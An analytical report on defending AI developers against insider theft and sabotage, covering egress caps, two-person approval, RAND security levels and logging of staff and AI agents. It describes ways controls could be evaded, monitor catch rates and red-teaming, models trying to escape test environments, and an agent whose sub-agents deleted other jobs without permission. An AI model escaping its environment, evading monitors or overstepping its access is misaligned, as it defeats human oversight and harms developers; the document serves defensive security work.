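Access limits and two-person approval still work, but some of the technical barriers behind them now offer less protection. Expert help from an AI model can show an insider how to get past a control that relied on their ignorance, such as a rule about which programs a laptop may run. It can't give a colleague's approval or speed up a slow network connection. AI developers can therefore offset the skill employees gain from AI by relying more on two-person approval and physical limits. These measures slow research down, and they protect model weights, which are large files, much better than know-how that fits in a short document.

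### What each control relies on

Access segmentation limits each person to the systems and information their work requires. Someone has to decide who belongs on the access list, and a technical barrier keeps everyone else out. AI help doesn't change the list, but it could help an insider get through the barrier, which is usually software that has to be configured correctly. In AISI's test of its own research platform, a model found a way through that kind of barrier for less than £150.

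| Control | What stops the insider | Effect of expert AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved software on staff laptops | Not knowing how to manage with approved programs | Weakens it |
| Software barriers between parts of the network | Not finding a flaw or a wrong setting | Weakens it |
| Two-person approval | A colleague's refusal | Makes a false request more convincing |
| Cap on outgoing data, set in software | The time a copy takes | May help the insider change the setting |
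| Cap on outgoing data, set by hardware | The time a copy takes | None without physical access |
| Network with no outside connection | The lack of any electronic route out | Little, unless the insider can carry a device out |

The cap on outgoing data, or egress limit, has two rows because its strength depends on what enforces it. If a program enforces the cap, anyone who takes control of the machine running that program can lift it, and AI agents are increasingly good at taking control of machines. If the cable's capacity sets the cap, the insider would have to enter the data centre and replace the cable.

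RAND made the same distinction in its 2024 report on model weights. From its fourth security level upwards, RAND recommends relying on hardware rather than software to enforce the rules at the most critical points. Its concern was governments that hoard unreported software flaws, but the same reasoning now applies, to a lesser degree, to an employee whose AI agent can find such flaws.

### How RAND would restrict access to weights

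SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders. It would stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Researchers would instead work through one of three restricted interfaces.

Under one option, researchers can access the model only through functions that the security team has reviewed. A researcher might send in text and get back the model's answer without ever seeing the weights. The review has to be strict, since a function that reveals one weight at a time reveals the whole model to someone who can call it often enough. This option is the most exposed to AI help, because an insider could use AI to find a leak that the reviewers missed.

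Another option lets researchers run any code in a secure environment that releases very little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year. The last option gives them complete freedom on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

| Level | Access to the weights | Limit on output | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Restricted interfaces only | About 1% of the weights' size a year, where researchers run their own code | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several for a full copy |
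| SL4 | Separate machines, with special-purpose hardware at every connection | About 5% a year across all connections, set by hardware | As SL3, plus at least 24 hours' wait before a change to the interface code |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network | Several people review anything that leaves; nobody works alone |

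For a one-terabyte model, the SL5 limit is 12 times looser than the SL4 limit, but SL5 relies more on people checking everything that leaves. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, partly because some of the necessary hardware did not exist.

RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access at SL3. At most 100 could run their own code with capped output, 50 could use the isolated network, and 20 could make copies of the weights. Nobody would have permanent access, and each full copy would need the consent of several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

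Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

Sella Nevo used a 2% risk per person as an illustration. At that rate, a group of 100 people with access has an 87% chance of including at least one who would leak the weights, and a group of 20 has a 33% chance. Cutting the group helps a great deal, but a 33% chance is still far too high. RAND's compromise of narrowing each person's access as well as giving access to fewer people therefore seems better than only reducing the number of people.

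### How long a theft takes

Suppose an insider gains access to a model's weights, which take up one terabyte, and starts sending them out. Whether the insider is an expert or a beginner, the transfer takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer. The table adds an invented 5% chance per day that the developer notices it. It also includes a copy one-tenth the size, for reasons explained below.

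| Speed limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Chance of detection | Time for 100 gigabytes | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 6% | 2.8 hours | 0.6% |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 99.7% | 12 days | 45% |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | Near certain | 29 years | Near certain |

The slowest speed is one of RAND's examples for SL3. At that speed, the transfer would take longer than the insider's career, so the developer hardly needs to detect it. At 100 kilobytes a second, whether the insider succeeds depends on how much data they have to send.

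Expertise can reduce the amount of data an insider has to steal. A model often performs well when its weights are stored at 4 bits each instead of the common 16, which takes a quarter of the space. Many models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and some of those parts might be dangerous on their own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size. AI help makes this advice more important, because an office manager who didn't know that a smaller copy could work can now ask.

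An insider might also use several accounts at once. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, sending out 100 gigabytes would take more than eight years from one account but only two months from all 50. AI makes it easier to take over colleagues' accounts, so a developer should cap the total for all accounts as well as the amount for each one.

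RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly harm it.

The objection about legitimate work is strongest for models that serve the public. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's SL4 limit of 5% a year comes to about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text, which is enough for about eight users who each receive 50 tokens a second. A company could run many protected copies, each with its own limit, but a popular chatbot would need an enormous number of them. A strict limit is much easier to apply to a model that only a few researchers use, and the company's newest and most valuable model could be one of these.

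Capping outgoing data can't protect know-how, because even a cap of 400 kilobytes an hour lets an insider send about 65,000 words an hour, more than enough to explain a secret training method. Developers have to protect such information by limiting who sees it. A cap also doesn't stop sabotage or misuse inside the company.

### What Anthropic and other developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published that May, describes four controls in some detail:

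- **Two-person approval.** An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's authorisation. The permission expires automatically.
- **Egress limits.** These apply to the environments that hold the weights.
- **Software allowlisting.** Staff computers run only programs that the company has approved.
- **Change control.** Some changes to code repositories that hold weights or security systems need additional reviews. Each change carries a cryptographic signature, and designated teams own the most critical code.

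These were among more than 100 controls. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic called the egress limits more unusual than the rest and "preliminary". It expected to eventually set them low enough to make it very hard for a thief to take the weights before anyone noticed. The limits in May 2025 were probably looser than that, and Anthropic did not publish the figure. The figure matters a great deal because a cap of 10 megabytes a second would do little more than create a record of the theft.

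Anthropic also made only a modest claim about allowlisting, which it credits with blocking "less sophisticated malware". An engineer's laptop has to run programming tools, which can do much of what a forbidden program would do. AI help probably weakens this control more than the other three.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. Four of them mainly hinder outsiders who have stolen a login:

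- physical security keys
- a rule that only approved devices can connect
- hourly logins for privileged accounts
- a check that requests come from approved network locations

An employee already has a key, an approved laptop and a desk in the right building, so controls that check for these do not stop employees from misusing their own accounts. The controls still make it harder for one employee to use another's account.

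The August report listed the same ten controls, according to ai.rud.is, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them and did not reveal which six. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the exceptions affect two-person approval or something less important.

Later that month, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Blocking by default improves security against an insider with expert help because the company no longer has to predict every route the insider might try. The insider has to find a route that the company opened on purpose, and the company can watch those routes more closely.

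Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop every insider. Its 2025 standard excludes those who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights, even though two-person approval is aimed at them.

Other developers' disclosures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Google lists insider-risk teams and background checks, which deal mainly with motive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the risks of released models and some risks of models used only internally. Its scope matters for theft because the model an insider most wants to steal may be unreleased.

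### When the second person says yes

Suppose one person in 1,000 is malicious, as in the earlier worked example. If a company picks two people independently, the chance that both are malicious is one in a million. This is the usual argument for two-person approval, and it makes the control look almost perfect.

Two-person approval can also fail when an honest approver is fooled. If 1 in 1,000 employees is malicious, and a malicious employee can fool an honest approver 5% of the time, the chance that a given requester is malicious and gets approval this way is 1 in 20,000. That is 50 times the chance that the requester and approver are both malicious.

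| How the request gets through | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both people are malicious | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Honest approver fooled 5% of the time | 0.001 × 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Honest approver fooled 20% of the time | 0.001 × 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| No approval needed | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |

The 20% row shows what might happen if AI made false requests much more convincing. A malicious request would be four times as likely to get past two-person approval, but the approval step would still stop four out of five. It would remain worth having, provided the developer did not rely on it alone.

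The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the two people are independent, but insiders often choose their accomplices, as many of the "ambitious leaders" in the CERT cases did. If one malicious insider in ten could recruit an approver, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as high.

Being able to choose the approver also helps a deceitful insider. Someone who has a 5% chance of fooling each colleague, and can quietly ask ten of them, has about a 40% chance that at least one agrees. A developer can prevent this by having the system assign approvers at random and report every refusal to the security team.

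#### Hurried approval

Approvers in a two-person system could develop the same approval fatigue as users of coding agents. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its employees' checks on its coding agent's commands were weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task.

Similarly, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated monitors had flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. As a result, those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

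Neither case involved a person reviewing a colleague's request for model weights, so neither shows how often such a request would succeed. An approver might well pay more attention to a rare request for the company's most valuable files. But if requests for weights become routine, 5% could be too optimistic.

#### Requests too long to check

An insider can use AI to write a detailed, technically correct justification, or a code change thousands of lines long with one harmful line in it. The approver may have only ten minutes to read it. This is a particular problem for sabotage, where the harmful line could be a small change to how a model learns.

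The approver can also use AI. Anthropic has Claude help its staff review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. For the most sensitive code, an insider with access to the same model can test a change on it first and submit only a version that the model accepts. The company could reduce this risk by giving reviewers instructions that most staff can't see. A simpler remedy is to reject any request that a person can't read in full. A request for access needs only a short form stating the model, purpose and duration.

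#### Emergency access

Companies often allow exceptions to their approval rules for emergencies, such as when something breaks at night and no approver answers. An insider with expert help might be able to cause such an emergency and then use the exception.

RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval for changes to security-relevant code, whether through an override button, a different route to the same files or a known flaw. At SL5, it would keep the rules in force even during an outage. Few companies could accept that for a service with paying customers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, and said it was working to reduce them.

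A developer that keeps an emergency access route can still prevent it from enabling a theft. At SL3, RAND asks for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. If emergency access skips the second signature but leaves a strict hardware cap in place, the transfer would still take the insider many months, and someone should have questioned the emergency by then.

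#### Administrators of the approval system

Whoever maintains the two-person approval software may be able to add an approver, edit the code or mark a request as approved. System administrators were the most common offenders in the CERT sabotage cases, so developers should take this weakness seriously.

RAND recommends treating changes to the code that guards the weights as seriously as access to the weights. Each change would need a security review and approval from at least two people. At SL4, a 24-hour wait gives other staff time to see the change and block it.

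Another of RAND's reasons for the wait is that an attacker who controls two employees' computers can propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The system checks for two accounts but cannot verify that different people are using them. An insider with an AI agent could try this after stealing only one account, since they already have their own. Requiring a physical key for each approval makes this much harder, although an insider in the same office has more chances to use a coworker's key than a hacker abroad does.

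### The cost to research

Two-person approval takes little staff time only when requests are rare. Suppose 100 researchers each make five requests a day. If an approver spends two minutes on each request, approvals take about 17 hours of work a day. If the approver spends 15 minutes, which might be enough to check the request properly, they take 125 hours, or the full working day of about 16 people. If a company requires approval for everything, its approvers will therefore probably spend only two minutes on each request. It would do better to require approval only for a few serious actions, such as copying a whole model, and to let researchers do everything else through interfaces that can't release the weights.

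Those interfaces also make some research harder. RAND points out that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, would break its SL3 rules because they give people full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rebuild such tools or use them in an isolated room.

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much work it takes to tighten security quickly. In April 2026, it began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The work went well beyond protecting weights, so this is an upper limit on the effort the weight controls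 required.

Isolated networks are the most disruptive measure. Early in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company planned to build a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security and measure the effect on productivity. It postponed the first phase from May to September so it could work on more ordinary improvements. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

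By October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* was more optimistic. The company had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose, though the update gives no figure. It had not focused on the physical security such a network would need.

Anthropic plans to start by running models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". This is a sensible first step because serving a finished model requires only receiving requests and returning answers, while researchers constantly need new ways to examine and change a model.

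OpenAI has also accepted delays to make its environments more secure, although its concern was that its own models might break out. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of jobs would stay paused until the company had moved them to upgraded environments. OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work first. An environment that a capable model can't escape should also be harder for an employee using that model to break out of, so a developer that accepts the delay may gain protection against both.

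## Can logging staff and their use of AI catch a malicious insider?

Logging can catch a malicious insider, but it works better for tracing a known incident than for identifying a future thief among all staff. Malicious employees are so rare that almost everyone an automated detector flags will be innocent. AI models can read far more records than people can, and Anthropic plans to have them do so across all its critical development work, though its monitoring still had large gaps in August 2026.

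### What an employer can watch

An AI developer can keep several kinds of records, and each suits a different kind of harm.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems and files | Someone opening projects unrelated to their job | Theft from the person's own area of work |
| Data movement | A large transfer, such as model weights | Know-how that someone memorises |
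| Conversations with company AI tools | Questions about getting past a control | Advice from a private model |
| AI agents' actions | Commands that probe systems or gather files | What the person wanted, unless the log includes their instructions |
| Code changes | A change that does something other than its stated purpose | Sabotage through training data |
| Decoys | Someone searching for things to steal | Misuse of access to the real files |

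Conversations with AI tools come closest to showing intent, because people may ask how to do something before they do it. But many employees of an AI developer ask alarming questions as part of their jobs. For instance, most of the transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search for dangerous biology conversations came from its own teams.

Decoys should produce far fewer false alarms, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a file that no project uses. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to install fake model weights and monitor them for unauthorised access.

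These records help only if someone examines them. Google had the network history of Linwei Ding's uploads for months before examining it. A company can't hire enough people to read the logs continuously, so an obvious remedy is to have an AI model do it.

### What Anthropic monitors

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two monitoring systems. In the first, the security team monitors servers and staff computers for outside attackers and malicious insiders, though Anthropic gives few details of how this works. The second looks for misbehaviour by Claude when employees use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It covers much of the same activity, although it wasn't built to catch people.

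For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. Each check also covered the earlier actions in the session. The model raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model discarded common kinds of false alarm, and software summarised what remained. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, 98% of 46 others and all 37 in a simpler set. It also caught all five real sessions that researchers had edited to include harmful actions. These tests left out the second model, so a genuine attack might still have been among the discarded flags.

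The tests also simulated a misbehaving AI rather than an obedient AI with a malicious user. If an engineer tells an agent to copy another team's code and it does, the agent has followed its instructions, so a monitor tuned to catch agents that depart from their instructions might not flag it.

By August, Anthropic was running two monitors at rates that varied widely by type of internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is. Some checks covered only the model's output, while others also covered the prompt, which includes the user's request. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes Anthropic samples each request independently.

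| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 20 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 64% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 4% |
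| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.4% |

Checking a quarter of the high-impact actions may be more useful for catching a human insider than checking all of the output in the first row, because only the high-impact actions include the person's instructions. Sampling a small share of traffic can still reveal a months-long habit, but it will probably miss a theft that takes one afternoon.

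ai.rud.is also reports that someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. Testing of this kind is valuable because monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Missing logs can make it hard to tell sabotage from an accident. In the incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee's unlogged agent started sub-agents without permission prompts, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If someone had accused the employee of sabotage, the company would have had trouble proving the accusation or clearing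 the employee's name.

Anthropic now checks most internal use of agents, but still only after it happens. A weekly review would come too late to stop a theft of weights unless a limit on outgoing data had slowed the transfer.

### The plan to log everything important

In February 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious plan to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would collect logs of "all critical AI-development activities" in one place and have AI search them for security threats, flawed training and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

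The target date is January 1, 2027, unchanged from Anthropic's May roadmap. As of October 19, Anthropic still listed the goal as unfinished. The October wording is "moving toward" such a state, so Anthropic could declare success with gaps remaining. Much also depends on what counts as critical. Training runs surely do, but a sales manager's search through research documents might not.

The company describes its roadmap goals as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments. Still, the plan is unusually specific about people. The Claude Code monitor targeted AI misbehaviour, whereas under this plan the company would treat both employees and AI models as insiders and search the same records for misbehaviour by either.

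### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. These figures are invented, and the detector's accuracy is optimistic, since no developer has published results this good for human insiders.

On average, the detector flags 1.8 of the two malicious employees and about 50 (1%) of the other 4,998. Each of the roughly 52 people flagged therefore has only a 3.5% chance of being malicious. For half of those flagged to be malicious, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,800 of the other employees.

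Running the detector repeatedly makes this worse. If it runs every week and wrongly flags different people each time, about 41% of the innocent staff, or roughly 2,000 people, will be flagged at least once in a year. If it keeps flagging the same people, perhaps because security engineers' work always looks suspicious, about 50 innocent employees will be under permanent suspicion.

The detector can still be useful despite its false alarms. If an investigator needs four hours to check each flagged person, one round takes about five working weeks, which is a small effort compared with losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But a flag justifies only a discreet check of the facts. An employer that suspended everyone flagged would punish about 28 innocent people for each guilty one.

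The odds improve quickly with more evidence. The table shows the effect of adding a second, independent check that keeps 90% of the guilty and only 5% of the innocent. The last row is for a separate case, where a document has already leaked and the culprit must be one of the 40 people who could open it.

| People checked | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
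|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 staff, one check | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| All 5,000 staff, two checks | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 40 people with access to a leaked document, one check | 0.9 | 0.4 | 70% |

The second check helps this much only if it relies on different evidence from the first. Two AI models that read the same transcript might both flag the same innocent sentence. It would be better to combine a check for unusual prompts with a check for unusual data transfers.

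Access limits also make logs more useful. If 3,000 people could have opened the leaked document, the last row would look much like the first.

### Tracing a leak at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly takes the second approach, searching for the leaker after a leak has happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* relays a report by The Information that cites one person familiar with the matter. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

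It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A person may be on the list only because they read a busy Slack channel, and the real source may be missing from it because they heard the news in conversation. The list gives investigators somewhere to start, but treating it as evidence of guilt would repeat the base-rate mistake on a smaller scale.

OpenAI also employs people for this work, and has advertised for investigators to detect insider threats by "correlating data from various sources", according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside and other threats*. OpenAI says its models also helped trace the hidden recorder, another case in which the company already knew something had happened.

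Both examples concern leaks of information. Tracing a leak is useful when the same person might leak again, and the risk of being traced may deter others. Tracing does little about stolen weights, because the thief needs to succeed only once.

### Blocking and restricting staff AI use

A developer can also restrict how its staff use AI. It could block outside AI services on company computers, limit its strongest internal models to certain roles, or have a model refuse requests that don't fit the user's job.

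Blocking outside AI services stops staff from pasting confidential material into them and moves more AI use onto tools that the company logs, but it doesn't cover an employee's own phone or a rented server. Blocking may also push honest staff onto private devices, where the company can't see their work either, so it can't easily measure how often this happens.

Whether most people follow a ban on outside AI services probably depends on convenience. Many users of coding agents switch off permission prompts that slow them down, and a ban on a useful tool would tempt them to get around it in the same way. AI developers' internal models are often better than anything available outside, so their employees give up less by complying. A ban also creates a new kind of false alarm, because an engineer who pastes an error message into a rival's chatbot has broken a rule and may look like a suspect.

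Restricting access by role is more useful for models without safeguards, because the models an insider could use privately are several months behind. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 staff need a model that helps with hacking, and the other 4,800 get a version that refuses. If the two malicious employees are equally likely to be any of the staff, the expected number with access to the unrestricted model falls from 2 to 0.08. A malicious employee without access can still use an open-weight model, so the restriction takes away only the newest capabilities.

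Anthropic already applies different safeguards to different users outside the company. Under its October 2024 plans, it would relax them for a partner only after assessing how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial the intended use would be. Its Claude Gov models, which refuse fewer national-security requests, are available only to people with at least a Secret clearance who work on accredited government networks. Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor how those people used the models, so this arrangement relies on vetting and any monitoring the government does.

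Refusals that depend on a person's job are harder to get right inside a research company. A request to test the boundary between two systems is routine from a security engineer and odd from a recruiter, but a researcher might have a good reason to make it once a year. A workable rule would be for the AI to refuse at first and for the researcher to apply for temporary access, which a second person would have to approve. The refused request would also leave a record, which would be a weak signal by itself, since curious people ask odd questions, but could matter alongside an unexplained transfer of data.

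### Could AI help the watcher more than the thief?

Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* presents the optimistic case. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that AI makes affordable many precautions that once took too much human work. It describes four of them:

- **Monitoring.** An AI checks every command that an employee types. It blocks the most suspicious ones before they run and flags others for later review.
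- **Trust displacement.** Employees lose the power to perform certain risky actions. They describe what they need in plain English, and an AI system administrator does it.
- **Finer permissions.** An AI writes and corrects the long, tedious rules that limit each program to exactly what it needs.
- **Investigation.** An AI looks into every automatic alert, including those that people would never have time to check.

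The first of these resembles two-person approval, except that the second approver never tires. It would also avoid much of the delay in offline monitoring. Anthropic has built something similar for AI models under test. It says that when a model tries to escape its test environment, a classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Checking employees' own commands would be harder, because employees do a much wider range of legitimate work.

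Redwood Research's best argument is that an insider gets few attempts, so even an imperfect monitor can make an attempt not worth the risk. Redwood also suggests that the model investigating a suspect shouldn't see any text the suspect wrote, so that the suspect can't persuade it to change its conclusions.

A developer's monitor can also be more capable than the model an insider runs privately, but companies may not use that advantage. In August, Anthropic's monitors ran on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although the company already had the stronger Mythos 5. Checking so much traffic with the strongest model would probably cost too much.

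Trust displacement could turn an AI administrator into a confused deputy, which uses its own access to do things the requester isn't allowed to do, unless it checked each requester's permissions before acting. Redwood also sets aside the possibility that the monitoring models are untrustworthy, and would add other safeguards to address it.

Redwood Research thinks it should be possible to drastically reduce the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data, but is "very unsure" about the effect on security overall. The distinction is sensible because anyone who steals weights has to send many commands and a lot of data through systems the company controls, which gives the company many chances to detect the theft. Monitoring those systems would not catch an employee who explains a training method to a competitor in person.

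### Privacy, trust and power over the logs

Logs of AI conversations are more personal than most workplace records because people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their doubts about their employer, sometimes on a work computer. EU data-protection law requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring and to keep it proportionate to its purpose. In Germany, the works council that represents staff must normally agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour. US law gives private employers more freedom to monitor their own systems, but federal labour law protects most employees' right to discuss pay and conditions with one another.

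Privacy can also conflict directly with security. A small minority of Anthropic's staff opted out of the Claude Code monitor, some because they worked with customers' data that the monitor couldn't yet protect properly. This left a gap in monitoring around some of the company's most sensitive material. Building a monitor that can handle such data would close the gap better than abolishing the opt-out.

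Developers also have to decide how long to keep the records. For its customers, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because it caught several attacks through hijacked accounts only by looking across many requests. Thirty days would be short for staff, since Ding's uploads went on for eleven months and Google didn't discover them until later. But a thief who could search years of logs on critical work would find most of the company's secrets there, so a developer should guard its logs about as carefully as the research they describe.

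Harming trust can also weaken security. A colleague reported Jizhong Chen at Apple, and Anthropic learned from an outside tip about the contractors who were using Mythos Preview. Employees who feel they are all treated as suspects may be less willing to report a colleague. In 2024, Anthropic planned to encourage staff to report risks, and a monitoring system that wrongly flagged hundreds of employees would work against that.

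Whistleblowers are the hardest people to distinguish from malicious insiders. An employee who believes the company is lying about safety may open files unrelated to their usual work, copy documents and contact someone outside the company. A thief does the same things, so a model told to look for "concerning behaviour" could flag both. A tool that traces press leaks will identify whistleblowers as readily as employees who leak gossip.

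In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its staff's channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy and gave them an informal way to ask about possible breaches. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* also proposes making it illegal for a developer to lie about compliance with its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply to anyone who exposed the lie. These measures help only if the people accused of wrongdoing can't read the reports or see who wrote them. The simplest protection is to keep the reporting channel outside the monitored systems and have someone independent of management run it.

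Whoever controls the logs can also search them for critics, union organisers or rivals for promotion, and might be able to delete records of their own conduct. The controls that developers use for model weights would also work for logs. Searching a named employee's records could require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and an independent body, such as a board committee, could keep a record of every search. Anthropic recommends that controls on AI use bind even the chief executive, but this would have little effect if the chief executive could search or edit the logs alone.

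## Should insider tiers be defined by access instead of skill?

Companies should define insider tiers by access, since they can check what each account can reach. They should assume that every insider has expert help, because they can't know how much skill an employee could quickly get from an AI model. State backing needs a separate label because it brings resources that an AI model can't supply.

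Anthropic already sorts insiders largely by access, although it calls the group with more access "sophisticated". RAND puts insiders in a single class and assumes they have little expertise.

### How Anthropic changed its definition

In March 2025, Anthropic included its own employees among the attackers that its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop. A footnote made one exception, for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, Anthropic rewrote the footnote and divided insider risk into two kinds:

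- **Basic** risk comes from insiders who have neither permanent nor temporary access to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated** risk comes from insiders who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

The new footnote excluded the sophisticated group, along with anyone working for a state. Under these definitions, a highly skilled hacker in the legal department is a basic insider, while a researcher who has never broken into anything may be a sophisticated one. Someone who reads only that Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" will probably think the term means spies.

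| Date | Insiders outside the standard or recommendation | Basis for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Skill and state backing |
| May 2025 | Anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights; anyone working for a state | Access and state backing |
| February 2026, advice to the industry | None, even with maximal access | Access |
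| July 2026, advice to the industry | None, even with maximal access | Access |

The 2025 definition of "sophisticated" insiders rightly depends on access, though the name suggests skill. If the word meant skilled, an office manager with a good AI agent might count as sophisticated, and Anthropic would no longer be promising to stop that person. Under the access definition, the office manager remains a basic insider however good the AI's advice is. AI help makes Anthropic's promise harder to keep without reducing the number of people the promise covers.

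Anthropic called the change a minor revision. In a later changelog, Anthropic explained that the ASL-3 standard responds to two dangers, neither of which depends much on theft by insiders. One is that many amateurs could use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. The other is that an AI able to do a junior researcher's work might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

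Anthropic also argued that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. But a single thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded copy, so the number of potential thieves is a poor guide to the number of eventual users. "Capable" could also refer to skill, in which case AI help makes the number larger, or to access, in which case Anthropic is assuming that few employees have or can request it.

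### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned that assumption within days. He pointed out that Anthropic had not explained "systems that process model weights" or disclosed how many employees could access them. He guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work with the weights by any means other than a tightly restricted interface. If so, the exclusion might apply to a large share of the technical staff.

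Greenblatt also noted that the change came about a week before Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections. He suspected that the company had been unable to meet the old requirement, though he acknowledged there could be innocent explanations. He thought most other developers had worse policies.

His most persuasive argument concerns organised criminals, whom the standard still covers. Criminals often break in by hijacking an employee's account. If they hijack the account of a researcher who works with the weights, they gain the same access that puts the researcher outside the standard. Anthropic can't keep its promise about criminals unless its controls work against someone with that access. Physical security keys may stop a hijacker abroad without stopping the researcher, but most of the protection against the two has to be the same.

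How much the exclusion matters depends on how many people it covers. The table uses the same invented company with 2,000 staff, where AI help raises the share of people without access who could get past the controls from 5% to 50%. The percentages in the table show what share of the malicious employees who could take the weights would fall outside a standard like Anthropic's.

| Staff who have or can request access | Share outside the standard, no AI help | Share outside the standard, with AI help |
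|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 67% |

If only 100 people can get access, AI help shifts most of the danger to employees the standard covers. If 1,000 people can, the standard leaves out two-thirds of the danger even with AI help, and Greenblatt's objection is very serious.

Anthropic later reduced the number of accounts with standing access, which makes theft harder. But an employee who can still request temporary access remains "sophisticated" under the 2025 definition, so the reduction doesn't settle how insider tiers should be defined.

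### Anthropic's advice on insiders with maximal access

In February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing controls for future models and instead described the safety arguments a developer should be able to make. One of these arguments covers insiders with maximal access, up to the chief executive. The 2025 standard did not cover the people with the most access, but in the new advice they are the hardest case a developer has to address.

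Anthropic's advice on malicious employees applies only at the highest of four capability thresholds, where AI could replace or dramatically accelerate leading research teams. At that threshold, Anthropic also recommends security against theft roughly equal to RAND's SL4. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights, and a theft that an employee had planned for months would not be opportunistic.

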